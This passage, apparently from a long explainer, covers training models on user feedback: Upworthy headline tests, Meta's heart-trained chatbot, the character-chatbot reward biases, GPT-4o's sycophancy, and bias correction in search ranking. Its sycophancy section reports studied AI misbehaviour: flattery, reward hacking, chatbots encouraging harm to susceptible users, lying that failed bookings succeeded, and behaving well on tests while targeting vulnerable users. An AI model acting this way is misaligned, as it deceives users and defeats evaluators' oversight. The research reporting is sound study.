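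A model has to divide the credit among these features by comparing many tests. If editors tended to put "shocking" in headlines that also had a strong curiosity gap, some of the credit for the gap could go to the word, making it partly a spurious correlate even though every comparison between whole headlines was randomised. Such combinations were likely at Upworthy, where editors, according to Matias and colleagues, had no concept of a control group and tested the packages they expected to be most influential.

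Many of the results were also noisy. Upworthy's packages averaged 3,569 views and 54 clicks each, and at that size one headline must beat another by more than a third for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In one example from Sudhir's slides, two headlines about the death penalty got 19 and 26 clicks from about 3,000 views each. The slides attribute the 38% difference in click-through rate to framing, but chance could easily produce a gap of seven clicks. Editors could also watch the results come in and stop a test whenever they were satisfied, which made a lucky headline more likely to win.

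Even if "shocking" did raise clicks on average, it need not do so in every headline. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, a study of 8,977 Upworthy tests, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) found an effect that changed direction. They scored each headline from 0 to 5 by how concrete its words were. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62, and names of people and places always score 5. Let $m$ be the average score of the headlines in a test. In their model, the effect of making one of these headlines more concrete, by two standard deviations, is

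$$0.168-0.058\,m$$

on the log-odds of a click. The effect is zero at about $m=2.9$. When the headlines in a test were vaguer than this, the more concrete ones tended to get more clicks, and when they were more specific, the vaguer ones did. The difference was large enough to be statistically significant below 2.58, which covered 8.7% of tests, and above 3.06, which covered 50.9%.

A model trained on all the tests together could learn that vague headlines do better, since this was true in about half of them. If it then made every headline vaguer, it would push them towards the range where vagueness loses clicks, which is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. The evidence for a turning point is only partly experimental, because nobody randomised how concrete a test's headlines were on average, and stories that invite vague headlines may differ in other ways.

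Upworthy's tests also don't show what happens when a word becomes common, because each test compared headlines for one article while the rest of the site stayed the same. A reader who sees "shocking" once in a hundred headlines may take it as a sign of something unusual, but it can't mean that when nearly half the headlines contain it. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* goes further and states that readers learn to distrust such patterns. That is plausible, but Upworthy's archive can't confirm it because it doesn't track individual readers over time. To test it, a site would have to randomly assign readers to see the word at different rates for weeks.

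A cautious system can avoid writing headlines unlike any in its log by choosing among drafts from the older system that produced the log. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, although its experiment on headlines used simulated rewards. Readers could still tire of the headlines if the method kept choosing the same kind.

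Even with these precautions, a click would not measure satisfaction. Upworthy's readers saw a headline, and sometimes an image, but not the article until they clicked, so, as Ye and colleagues point out, the article could not affect the click. The archive does not record whether people finished the article or were glad they had read it. If the word "shocking" makes people click but leaves them disappointed, a model trained on clicks will still be rewarded for using it, even if the clicks come from a perfect experiment.

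Some headline features probably do cause clicks. Matias describes an analysis of 22,743 Upworthy tests in which negative words in headlines raised click-through rates and positive words lowered them. The result held after the researchers removed tests with doubtful randomisation. A model trained on these clicks would be rewarded for writing gloomier headlines, whether or not readers wanted gloomier news.

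*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as the overuse of otherwise legitimate cues. A headline can fairly call some stories shocking, and editors can judge which ones. Upworthy's editors sometimes published a headline that hadn't received the most clicks. The DPO model learned from the test results, but its training included no information about when an editor would have overruled them.

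## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Chatbot users read an answer before reacting to it, whereas Upworthy's readers had to click before they could see an article, so a heart or a thumbs-up should be better evidence of quality than a click. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots partly on such reactions, and both reported that their chatbots picked up unintended habits, such as saying goodbye too early or agreeing too readily.

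### Hearts on Meta AI

People who use Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. About 0.1% of replies get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their metric partly because hearts predicted which new users would stay. Users whose share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. The analysis adjusted for first-day usage, but it doesn't show that earning a heart brings anyone back, because people who warm to chatbots quickly may both give more hearts and return more often.

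The training and testing went as follows:

1. The researchers took a million replies from the log, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and recorded whether the user had added a heart. Because hearts are so rare, they oversampled them to make up 10% of the data.
2. They trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the hearts. On later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time.
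3. They compared P[Love] with the results of A/B tests on ten earlier chatbots. The average score of each chatbot's replies to 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in its heart rate.
4. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. Each version wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward, with a KL penalty. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety one, both based on paid annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
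5. They randomly assigned Meta AI's users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose along with the P[Love] score, unlike bookings in the Airbnb example, which stayed the same while the reward score rose. The P[Love] score rose by 18% and 33%, and hearts rose by 9.7% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and 28% (19% to 37%). These intervals treat every message as independent, although one user can send many, so the true uncertainty is greater and the 9.7% rise could be due to chance.

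Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry reward score has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. Under the helpfulness reward model, a gap of 0.25 means that the version without hearts would beat the version with the most weight on them about 56% of the time.

### Why "bye" spread

Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. The version trained with the most weight on hearts then began to end chats that users had not finished. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who kept typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

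The confounder is the end of a satisfying chat, which makes both a farewell and a heart reaction more likely. Writing "bye" in the middle of a chat doesn't make the chat more satisfying, so "bye" is a spurious correlate. It is a clearer example than "Happy Monday!" because no researcher planted it and real users saw the result.

Nobody randomised the word "bye" on its own, so it may have led users to give a few more hearts, but it can't explain much of the 28% rise. Even if the word doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of replies would increase hearts by only about 2%.

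Han and colleagues suspect that tone explains more of the rise. After training, replies were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warm reply is most likely to please. If they are right, a warmer tone raises the metric, and it may sometimes help the user too, since a lonely person may be better off for a kind reply. But it does little for someone who wants a correct fact, and the researchers found P[Love] poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

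The way they counted hearts allows another explanation. Suppose a chat has $n$ replies on average and earns $q$ hearts, most of them at the end. The heart rate per reply is then

$$h=\frac{q}{n}$$

If the chatbot ends chats sooner, the number of replies, $n$, falls and the rate of hearts per reply, $h$, rises, even if no user gives an extra heart. Shortening the average chat from 10 replies to 7.8 would raise the rate by 28%. Early farewells would then cause the metric to rise, but only by shrinking its denominator. Counting hearts per user would distinguish this effect from a real increase in enthusiasm.

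P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom add a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Removing such examples with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. The rate of safety violations on their test prompts still rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% in both versions trained on hearts.

A log of hearts also lacks pairs of answers to the same prompt. To find out how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public data set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the single answers. Its accuracy at ranking pairs was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. But random selection meant that the good and bad answers came from the same mix of prompts, so the test left out the confounding in the real log, where replies with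 hearts come disproportionately from friendly chats.

They dealt with this by putting less weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repeated farewells, although "bye" was still nearly three times as common as with no weight on hearts. They suggest it would be better to reward a likely heart only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would allow a farewell at the end of a chat but not in the middle.

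### Four biases in Meta's character chatbots

Meta also lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The team's stated goal was engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

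The main reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team also trained models to predict users' own reactions, including thumbs-up and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model. But Nie and colleagues concluded that neither was suitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

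- Delayed feedback: users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. The reward model therefore prefers a long answer to a question that might have led to a better one.
- Endings: users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, flattery and "have a good night" are common.
- Types of conversation: the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model can reduce its error by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply.
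- Earlier turns: a reward model can rely on signs that the user was already satisfied before the latest reply.

Conversation endings produce a spurious correlate, as they did with hearts. The type of conversation and the user's earlier mood are confounders, but they don't always do harm. A reward that depended only on the user's side of the conversation would add the same amount to every possible reply, so it could not favour one over another. Harm arises when the wording of a reply is a clue to the type of conversation. For example, if romantic chats get more thumbs-up, an endearment could raise the score of a reply to someone who only wants a picture of a boat.

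Clarifying questions are a different problem, because asking one probably does lower the chance of an immediate thumbs-up. The reward model can predict that reaction correctly and still lead to worse conversations. Rewarding responses that get another message from the user instead would remove the penalty on questions and discourage early farewells, but it would also reward answers so incomplete that the user has to ask again.

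Nie and colleagues used the predictions of thumbs-up and continuation only to choose which replies to train on. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the reward models rank them, and the next version learns to imitate the best one. This limits how far training can push the score, since the next version imitates only replies that an existing model wrote.

### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, the team checked how often its reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's. It checked conversations with the public separately from those with staff and contractors. The team then compared the versions in seven-day A/B tests.

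| Version | Reward model's win rate, public | Reward model's win rate, internal | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest score on public conversations, but users engaged with it less deeply. Depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the fall is only just statistically significant. The new version is unlikely to have lowered depth by attracting more casual users, because breadth hardly changed.

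Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the reward, meaning that training had pushed it towards replies the reward model scored unreliably. In that case the score stopped predicting the metric, and an A/B test could catch this because it measured the metric directly. The team also blames heavy use of emojis, but it reports emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, down from 27.8% in version 1. Without knowing which features the reward model overvalued, we can't say whether they were spurious correlates or useful features that the chatbot overused.

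After this failure, the team set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal. Little evidence supports that ceiling. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on public conversations and were among the most successful, although Nie and colleagues write that all the versions after 12 stayed within it. A second reward model, which judged replies in pairs, did put version 14 just below the ceiling, at 64%. The gap between public and internal conversations distinguishes version 12 better, at 27 points compared with at most 11 for the others in the table. But there was only one clear failure, so any rule that fits these results could fail on the next version.

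### Keeping track of emojis and catchphrases

The same team looks for misleading features before they spread. It defines each feature as a simple function of a reply, such as the number of emojis or whether the reply contains "I feel like". It compares how common the feature is in preferred and rejected replies, and in the model's output after each stage of training. A feature that is much more common in preferred replies might earn reward without making replies better. Before training the reward model, the team also removes pairs whose two replies differ too much in length or number of emojis.

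A chatbot can learn to use a feature more often even when the reward model cannot see it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Another possibility is that the reward model favoured cheerful wording, which the chatbot tended to write alongside emojis, so training reinforced emojis indirectly.

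The team therefore also cleaned the conversations it used as training prompts. The chatbot had used "OMG" in about 4% of replies and "mind blown" in about 3%. A program that removed such phrases from the training data and prompts reduced repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

Tracking can only detect features that somebody thinks to measure, and it doesn't show whether the metric itself is a good one. If a character's flirting or flattery makes people talk for longer than they would like, both breadth and depth rise, and the result looks like an improvement in A/B tests.

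### How the sycophantic GPT-4o passed its tests

Besides the thumbs ratings, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

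OpenAI also said the ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This doesn't help with sycophancy, because users who are pleased to hear that they are right have little reason to press thumbs-down.

Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve launches specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B test compared thumbs ratings, users' choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use, so it judged the model partly by the same kind of response that training had rewarded. If flattery earns thumbs-up, such a test can confirm that users reward it but can't show whether it makes the answers better.

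Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. Despite these concerns, the company launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier statement, it had said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term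 satisfaction.

Other companies' models are sycophantic too, so OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings can't be the whole explanation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

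### Do people give higher ratings to agreement?

If OpenAI's explanation is right, agreeing with users raises a chatbot's ratings but doesn't make it more beneficial to them. Testing this requires an experiment that varies how much a chatbot agrees with users and measures both their ratings and its effects on them.

Cheng and colleagues ran three such experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to take the participant's side or not.

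Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic models more and said they were 13% more likely to return to them. In the live chats, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those in the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group.

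The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the study shows that the agreement caused the higher ratings. The evidence that the agreement also did harm is strongest for the Reddit disputes, where outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take "neutral" replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from dislike of criticism rather than liking for flattery. A reward model trained on the ratings would favour agreement either way. Participants also don't seem to have realised that the chatbot was taking their side, since they rated the two kinds of reply as about equally objective (Fortune, 2026).

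One of these experiments is also relevant to the extra hearts at Meta AI because it separately varied the style of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on participants' quality ratings. So cheerfulness may not explain all the extra hearts, and more agreement could have contributed. The comparison is limited, though, because giving a considered rating of advice about a quarrel is different from giving a heart in a casual chat.

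Brayden Hall and William Hart published an experiment in 2026 in which 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots, as described in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026). One chatbot validated the participant's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful messages. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

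This is useful evidence that what people enjoy can differ from what makes them think. But the experiment covered only one conversation on one kind of subject, and it relied on people's own reports of whether they had learned something. Lee points out that it did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

A larger experiment had a more reassuring result. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 kinds of decision, including moral, strategic and factual ones. The model was measurably sycophantic, giving more reasons for whatever the person already leaned towards. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to the predictions of most experts surveyed for the study. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect, but participants did not prefer the more sycophantic versions. Schwardmann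 also found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic.

The two sets of results can both be true. Cheng's participants were judging replies about their own conduct, where criticism hurts, while many of the decisions in Schwardmann's study had less to do with whether the participant was a good person. Cheng and colleagues also compared taking someone's side with opposing them, which is a larger contrast than varying the amount of flattery around informative advice. If this explanation is right, ratings from personal conversations will reward agreement more than ratings from other uses, and a reward model trained on both could make a chatbot more agreeable in those other uses too.

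People may also give high ratings to agreement because they mistake it for accuracy. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered for May 2026, could test this. Participants answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's response to most of them, estimate whether it is correct and rate it from one to five stars. The trial varies when they learn the correct answers. If agreeable but wrong responses no longer get higher ratings once people know the correct answers, showing users the facts before asking for a rating would help. If those responses are still rated higher, people are rewarding the agreement itself.

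### Learning which users to flatter

A model can learn to flatter users who reward flattery, even if most users don't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, before the GPT-4o episode and Meta's two reports. They started with safety-trained chatbots, mainly an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers repeatedly trained each chatbot on the feedback to its latest replies.

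Within a few rounds, the chatbots learned harmful ways to earn positive feedback. In simulated therapy, they encouraged drug use, theft or violence when users wanted to hear that such behavior was all right. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In these simulations, the encouragement and the lie improved the metric, positive feedback, but not the target.

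The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others made their own decisions and gave better feedback to sound advice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with everyone else.

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective shows why a model can learn to target even a small group of users. The best policy for a prompt depends on the rewards for replies to that prompt, not on how many other users send similar ones. A small group provides fewer examples to learn from, but targeting it is no less rewarding. The group's size also makes the problem hard to see in an average. If the chance of a harmful reply rises from 0 to 50% for 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only one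 percentage point.

Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward it. They concede that one setting, in which users try something harmful and enjoy it, is unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a few real people would reward bad advice, and later evidence makes that easier to believe. Cheng and colleagues found that none of the personal traits they measured significantly changed how much people preferred sycophantic replies, which suggests that the preference is not confined to a gullible minority. Meta's largest gains in hearts came from emotional conversations, but that could happen without the chatbot singling out vulnerable users, and the A/B test did not measure whether it did.

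Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harm. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the chatbot's test scores but barely changed its behaviour in therapy conversations.

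The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

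## Correcting the log with experiments, weights and adjustment

Experiments give some users worse items than they would otherwise get, so researchers have looked for ways to correct an ordinary log with only a small experiment, or without one.

### What an experiment costs

Tests accounted for 22.9% of Upworthy's traffic, according to Ye and colleagues. In the test won by the headline about Yoko Ono, the three headlines together got 68 clicks from 8,048 views. At the winner's click rate of 1.24%, the same views would have produced about 100 clicks, roughly 32 more. News also goes stale within a day or two, so a long test can end after most readers have lost interest.

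An adaptive experiment, or bandit algorithm, loses fewer clicks than a standard A/B test because it sends more visitors to whichever headline is doing best so far. LOLA, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, also uses a language model to predict each headline's click rate. The algorithm treats the prediction as if it were earlier data, such as one click in 100 views. In simulations with Upworthy's data, LOLA beat standard A/B testing by 8–9% when traffic was scarce and by 4–5% when it was more plentiful.

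Data from adaptive experiments is harder to train on. Losing headlines get few views, and the share of visitors who see each headline changes as the test goes on. If people click more at some hours than at others, a plain average mixes the headline's appeal with the time of day. Engineers can correct for this only if the site stored the probability of each display.

For ranked lists, a small experiment can correct a much larger log. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel did this with a search engine for scientific articles in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016). For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with one picked at random from the first 21. The researchers used the swaps to measure position bias, much as Thumbtack did. They trained on clicks from 21 days of ordinary rankings.

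Some companies may not need to swap any results. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, point out that most have already used more than one ranker, so the same result has often appeared at different positions. They call using this data "intervention harvesting". It works best when the company assigned the rankers to users at random, as in an A/B test.

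### Weighting each response

Suppose a news site always shows item A at the top, where every reader notices it, and item B lower down, where 40% do. In 100 showings, A gets 30 clicks and B gets 20. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that the reader noticed the item, so a click on B counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5. B's score is 20 × 2.5/100 = 0.50, and A's is 0.30. B is the better item because half of the readers who notice it click on it.

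To see why this works, let $r$ be the probability that a reader who notices an item clicks it, and $\theta$ the probability of noticing its position. In the position-based click model, the click $c$, which is 1 or 0, has an average of $\theta r$. The weighted click therefore has the average

$$E\!\left[\frac{c}{\theta}\right]=\frac{\theta r}{\theta}=r$$

The position no longer affects the average score, so the estimate is unbiased.

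Joachims and colleagues extend the proof to whole rankings. They score a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower total is better. To estimate the total for a new ranker, they divide each clicked item's new position by its old propensity and sum the results. In the example, putting A first gives 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3, and putting B first gives 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.1, so B should go first. With raw clicks the totals are 0.7 and 0.8, and A would stay on top. The estimate uses only clicks, so it never treats an item that nobody noticed as one that people disliked.

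The proof requires that every relevant item had some chance of being noticed, and that the propensities depend only on things the log records. Mistaken clicks don't change which ranker scores best, given enough data, as long as people click irrelevant results equally often at every position. The 2005 eye-tracking study of Google users suggests that they don't, since students clicked the top result even when the one below was better. Joachims and colleagues note that a more complex propensity model can allow for this.

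The same method works for star ratings, where the propensity is the chance that a user chooses to rate. In the earlier song example, 90% of listeners who would give five stars rate the song, as do 40% of those who would give three, so 100 listeners leave 18 fives and 32 threes. Dividing each count by its propensity gives 20 fives and 80 threes, which yield the true average of 3.4. But nobody could work out those propensities from the log alone, because it contains no opinions from people who didn't rate.

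Weights can also correct for price. In the example of 1,000 cheap and 1,000 expensive Airbnb listings, the probability that a title contains "affordable" is 0.8 for a cheap listing and 0.2 for an expensive one. With one viewer per listing, there are 240 bookings of cheap listings with the word in their titles and 20 of expensive ones. Dividing by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 300 and 100, a total of 400 bookings, or 20% of the 2,000 listings. The same weighting for titles without the word also gives 20%, so the word has no effect, the same result as backdoor adjustment.

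If a language model wrote the logged text, its own output probabilities are the propensities. Let $\pi_0$ be the old policy and $\pi$ a new one. The average response $Y$ that the new policy would get for prompt $x$ is

$$E_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,Y\right]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,E[Y\mid x,y]$$

because $\pi_0$ cancels. A firm can therefore evaluate a new policy on an old log if it stored the old probabilities. Titles written by human hosts come with no such numbers, so engineers have to estimate them.

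### Noise, clipping and overlap

Dividing by a small propensity magnifies random variation. The variance of $c/\theta$ for one showing is $r/\theta-r^2$. For item B this is 1.0, compared with 0.25 if everyone noticed it, so the site needs four times as many showings to measure B with the same precision. At a position that only 5% of readers notice, it would need 39 times as many. Even in the worked example, B's lead of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the lead could be due to chance.

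Weights on text can be very large. If a new policy makes each of 100 successive words 10% more likely than the old one did, the weight on that passage is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, and that one passage can determine the whole estimate.

Clipping limits the weights by setting a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.5, each click on B counts as 2 instead of 2.5. B's score falls to 0.40, which is too low, but its standard error falls from 0.10 to 0.08. With a minimum of 1, the score is the raw click rate.

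Joachims and colleagues tested these trade-offs with simulated clicks on real search data. When clicks were few, a ranker trained on raw clicks did better than a weighted one, and clipping helped the weighted one. With more clicks, the weighted ranker came close to one trained on complete expert ratings, while the ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved. In tests with the wrong propensities, overestimating small ones did little harm, but underestimating them could be damaging. Thumbtack had underestimated small propensities in its old estimates of position bias.

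On the scientific search engine, Joachims and colleagues trained both kinds of ranker on about 7,200 real clicks. For each search, they then mixed the two rankers' results into one list and counted the clicks on each ranker's results. The weighted ranker won 95 searches and lost 60, with 102 ties, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

Another way to reduce noise is to predict the response with a model and use weights only to correct the model's errors. Let $o$ be 1 if the system showed a user an item and 0 if it didn't, $p$ the propensity in the log, and $m$ the model's prediction. The doubly robust estimate of the response is

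$$m+\frac{o}{p}\,(Y-m)$$

For users who didn't see the item, this is just the prediction. For those who did, it adds the prediction's error, scaled up to represent everyone else. If the true average response is $\mu$ and the true propensity $p_0$, and showing the item was otherwise unrelated to the response, the estimate is wrong on average by

$$(m-\mu)\left(1-\frac{p_0}{p}\right)$$

This is zero if either the prediction or the propensity is right, which is why the estimate is called doubly robust. Suppose people would watch a video for 40 seconds on average, but a model predicts 35. The app shows the video to 25% of users but records the propensity as 20%. Weighting alone gives 50 seconds, while the doubly robust estimate is 41.25, closer to the true average than either the prediction or the weighted estimate. The formula requires a record of who saw the item, so it is easier to apply to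 what an app displayed than to what a reader noticed on the page.

Neither method can make up for a lack of overlap, where the old system never did what the new one would do. If a ranker always returns the same order, every other order has a propensity of zero, and the log has no examples of it to weight. The doubly robust estimate is then just the model's prediction.

### Results on real search logs

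Researchers tested most of these corrections on simulated clicks until Baidu, the Chinese search engine, published a log of 1.2 billion search sessions. In the first experiments on it, four correction methods did no better overall than training on raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected problems with those experiments because a random order scored higher than every trained ranker. Placeholder pages made up about a fifth of the log, and the original team had taken its propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data.

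Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the propensities, retrained the rankers and judged the results by experts' relevance ratings for 6,985 searches. Position bias was strong, and four ways of measuring it gave broadly similar estimates. Models that allowed for it predicted clicks better but did not consistently produce better rankings according to the experts' ratings. An untuned version of BM25, a standard formula that scores how well a page's words match the query, beat all of these click-trained rankers.

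The researchers also trained six language models from scratch. The table shows how well each ranked the ten best results. Higher scores are better, and a random order scores about 6.7.

| How the model learned | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weights | Another correction for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| From each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| From whole lists of results | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

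Propensity weights made both kinds of model worse, and one of them performed worse than a random ordering. Learning from whole lists made more difference than any correction.

Hager and colleagues could not settle why the corrections failed. The models learned from clicks on the top ten results, whereas the experts also rated pages much further down, and fewer than 13% of the test searches appeared in the training log. Experts may also value different pages from the people searching, in which case a correction could improve predictions of clicks without better matching the experts' preferences. The success on the scientific search engine is compatible with this explanation, because that test counted clicks.

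Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, found similarly small gains on logs from Sogou, another Chinese search engine. On a scale where 1 is the ideal order of ten results, training on raw clicks scored 0.867, correcting for position alone scored 0.866, and the best of five corrections scored 0.868. The gain was larger for the top result alone, where one method raised the score from 0.699 to 0.725. That method tries to separate the effect of position from a good ranker's tendency to put better results higher.

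Replacing the clicks with a language model's judgements of relevance helped more than correcting them, and a model trained on those judgements scored 0.882 on the ten-result measure. Clicks still worked better for the most common searches, where many pages match the query and people's choices show which ones they trust.

### When position and quality cannot be separated

The comparison of items A and B depended on knowing that 40% of readers notice the lower position, which the click log alone can't show. B would also get 20 clicks if 80% of readers noticed the position and 25% of those clicked, and A would then be the better item. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) warn in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* that many combinations of position and relevance can explain the same clicks, while standard methods return one answer with no measure of confidence. Their own model gives a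 range of plausible values for each. They concede that its training could in theory shrink the range to a point, so they treat the range as a rough guide.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when a log does contain enough information. They studied two-tower models, which are popular in industry. One network gives item $d$ a relevance score $g_d$, another gives position $k$ a score $b_k$, and the click probability is

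$$P(\text{click})=\sigma(b_k+g_d)$$

If each item appears at only one position, adding any number to $b_k$ and subtracting it from the scores of all the items at position $k$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The data then can't show whether an item at one position is better than an item at another.

Moving items between positions solves this, even if only some of them move. If one item appears at positions 1 and 2, another at 2 and 3, and so on, they link all the positions. Without such swaps, the model can compare similar items at different positions, as long as it gives similar items similar scores. But the more features engineers use to describe items, the harder it is to find two that are alike. Adding other influences on attention also makes linking harder, because five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations that the data must link.

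Hager and colleagues also asked whether a log is harder to learn from when the ranker that produced it was good. It isn't if the data link the positions and the new model describes users' behaviour correctly. If the model's errors are related to where the old ranker put items, its estimates get worse. In one simulation, the old ranker used 136 features and the new model only 100, as might happen if a company forgot to document an old ranking rule. The estimates of position bias were wrong, and the error grew as the old ranking became less random.

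Weighting each item by its chance of appearing where it did removed the extra error when the old ranker had some randomness, but had no effect when the order was fixed. The model's own errors remained in every case.

Companies may not notice such failures. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, a 2026 paper, points out that practitioners find it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Thumbtack discovered its mistake only by running swaps.

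### Subtracting what recorded confounders explain

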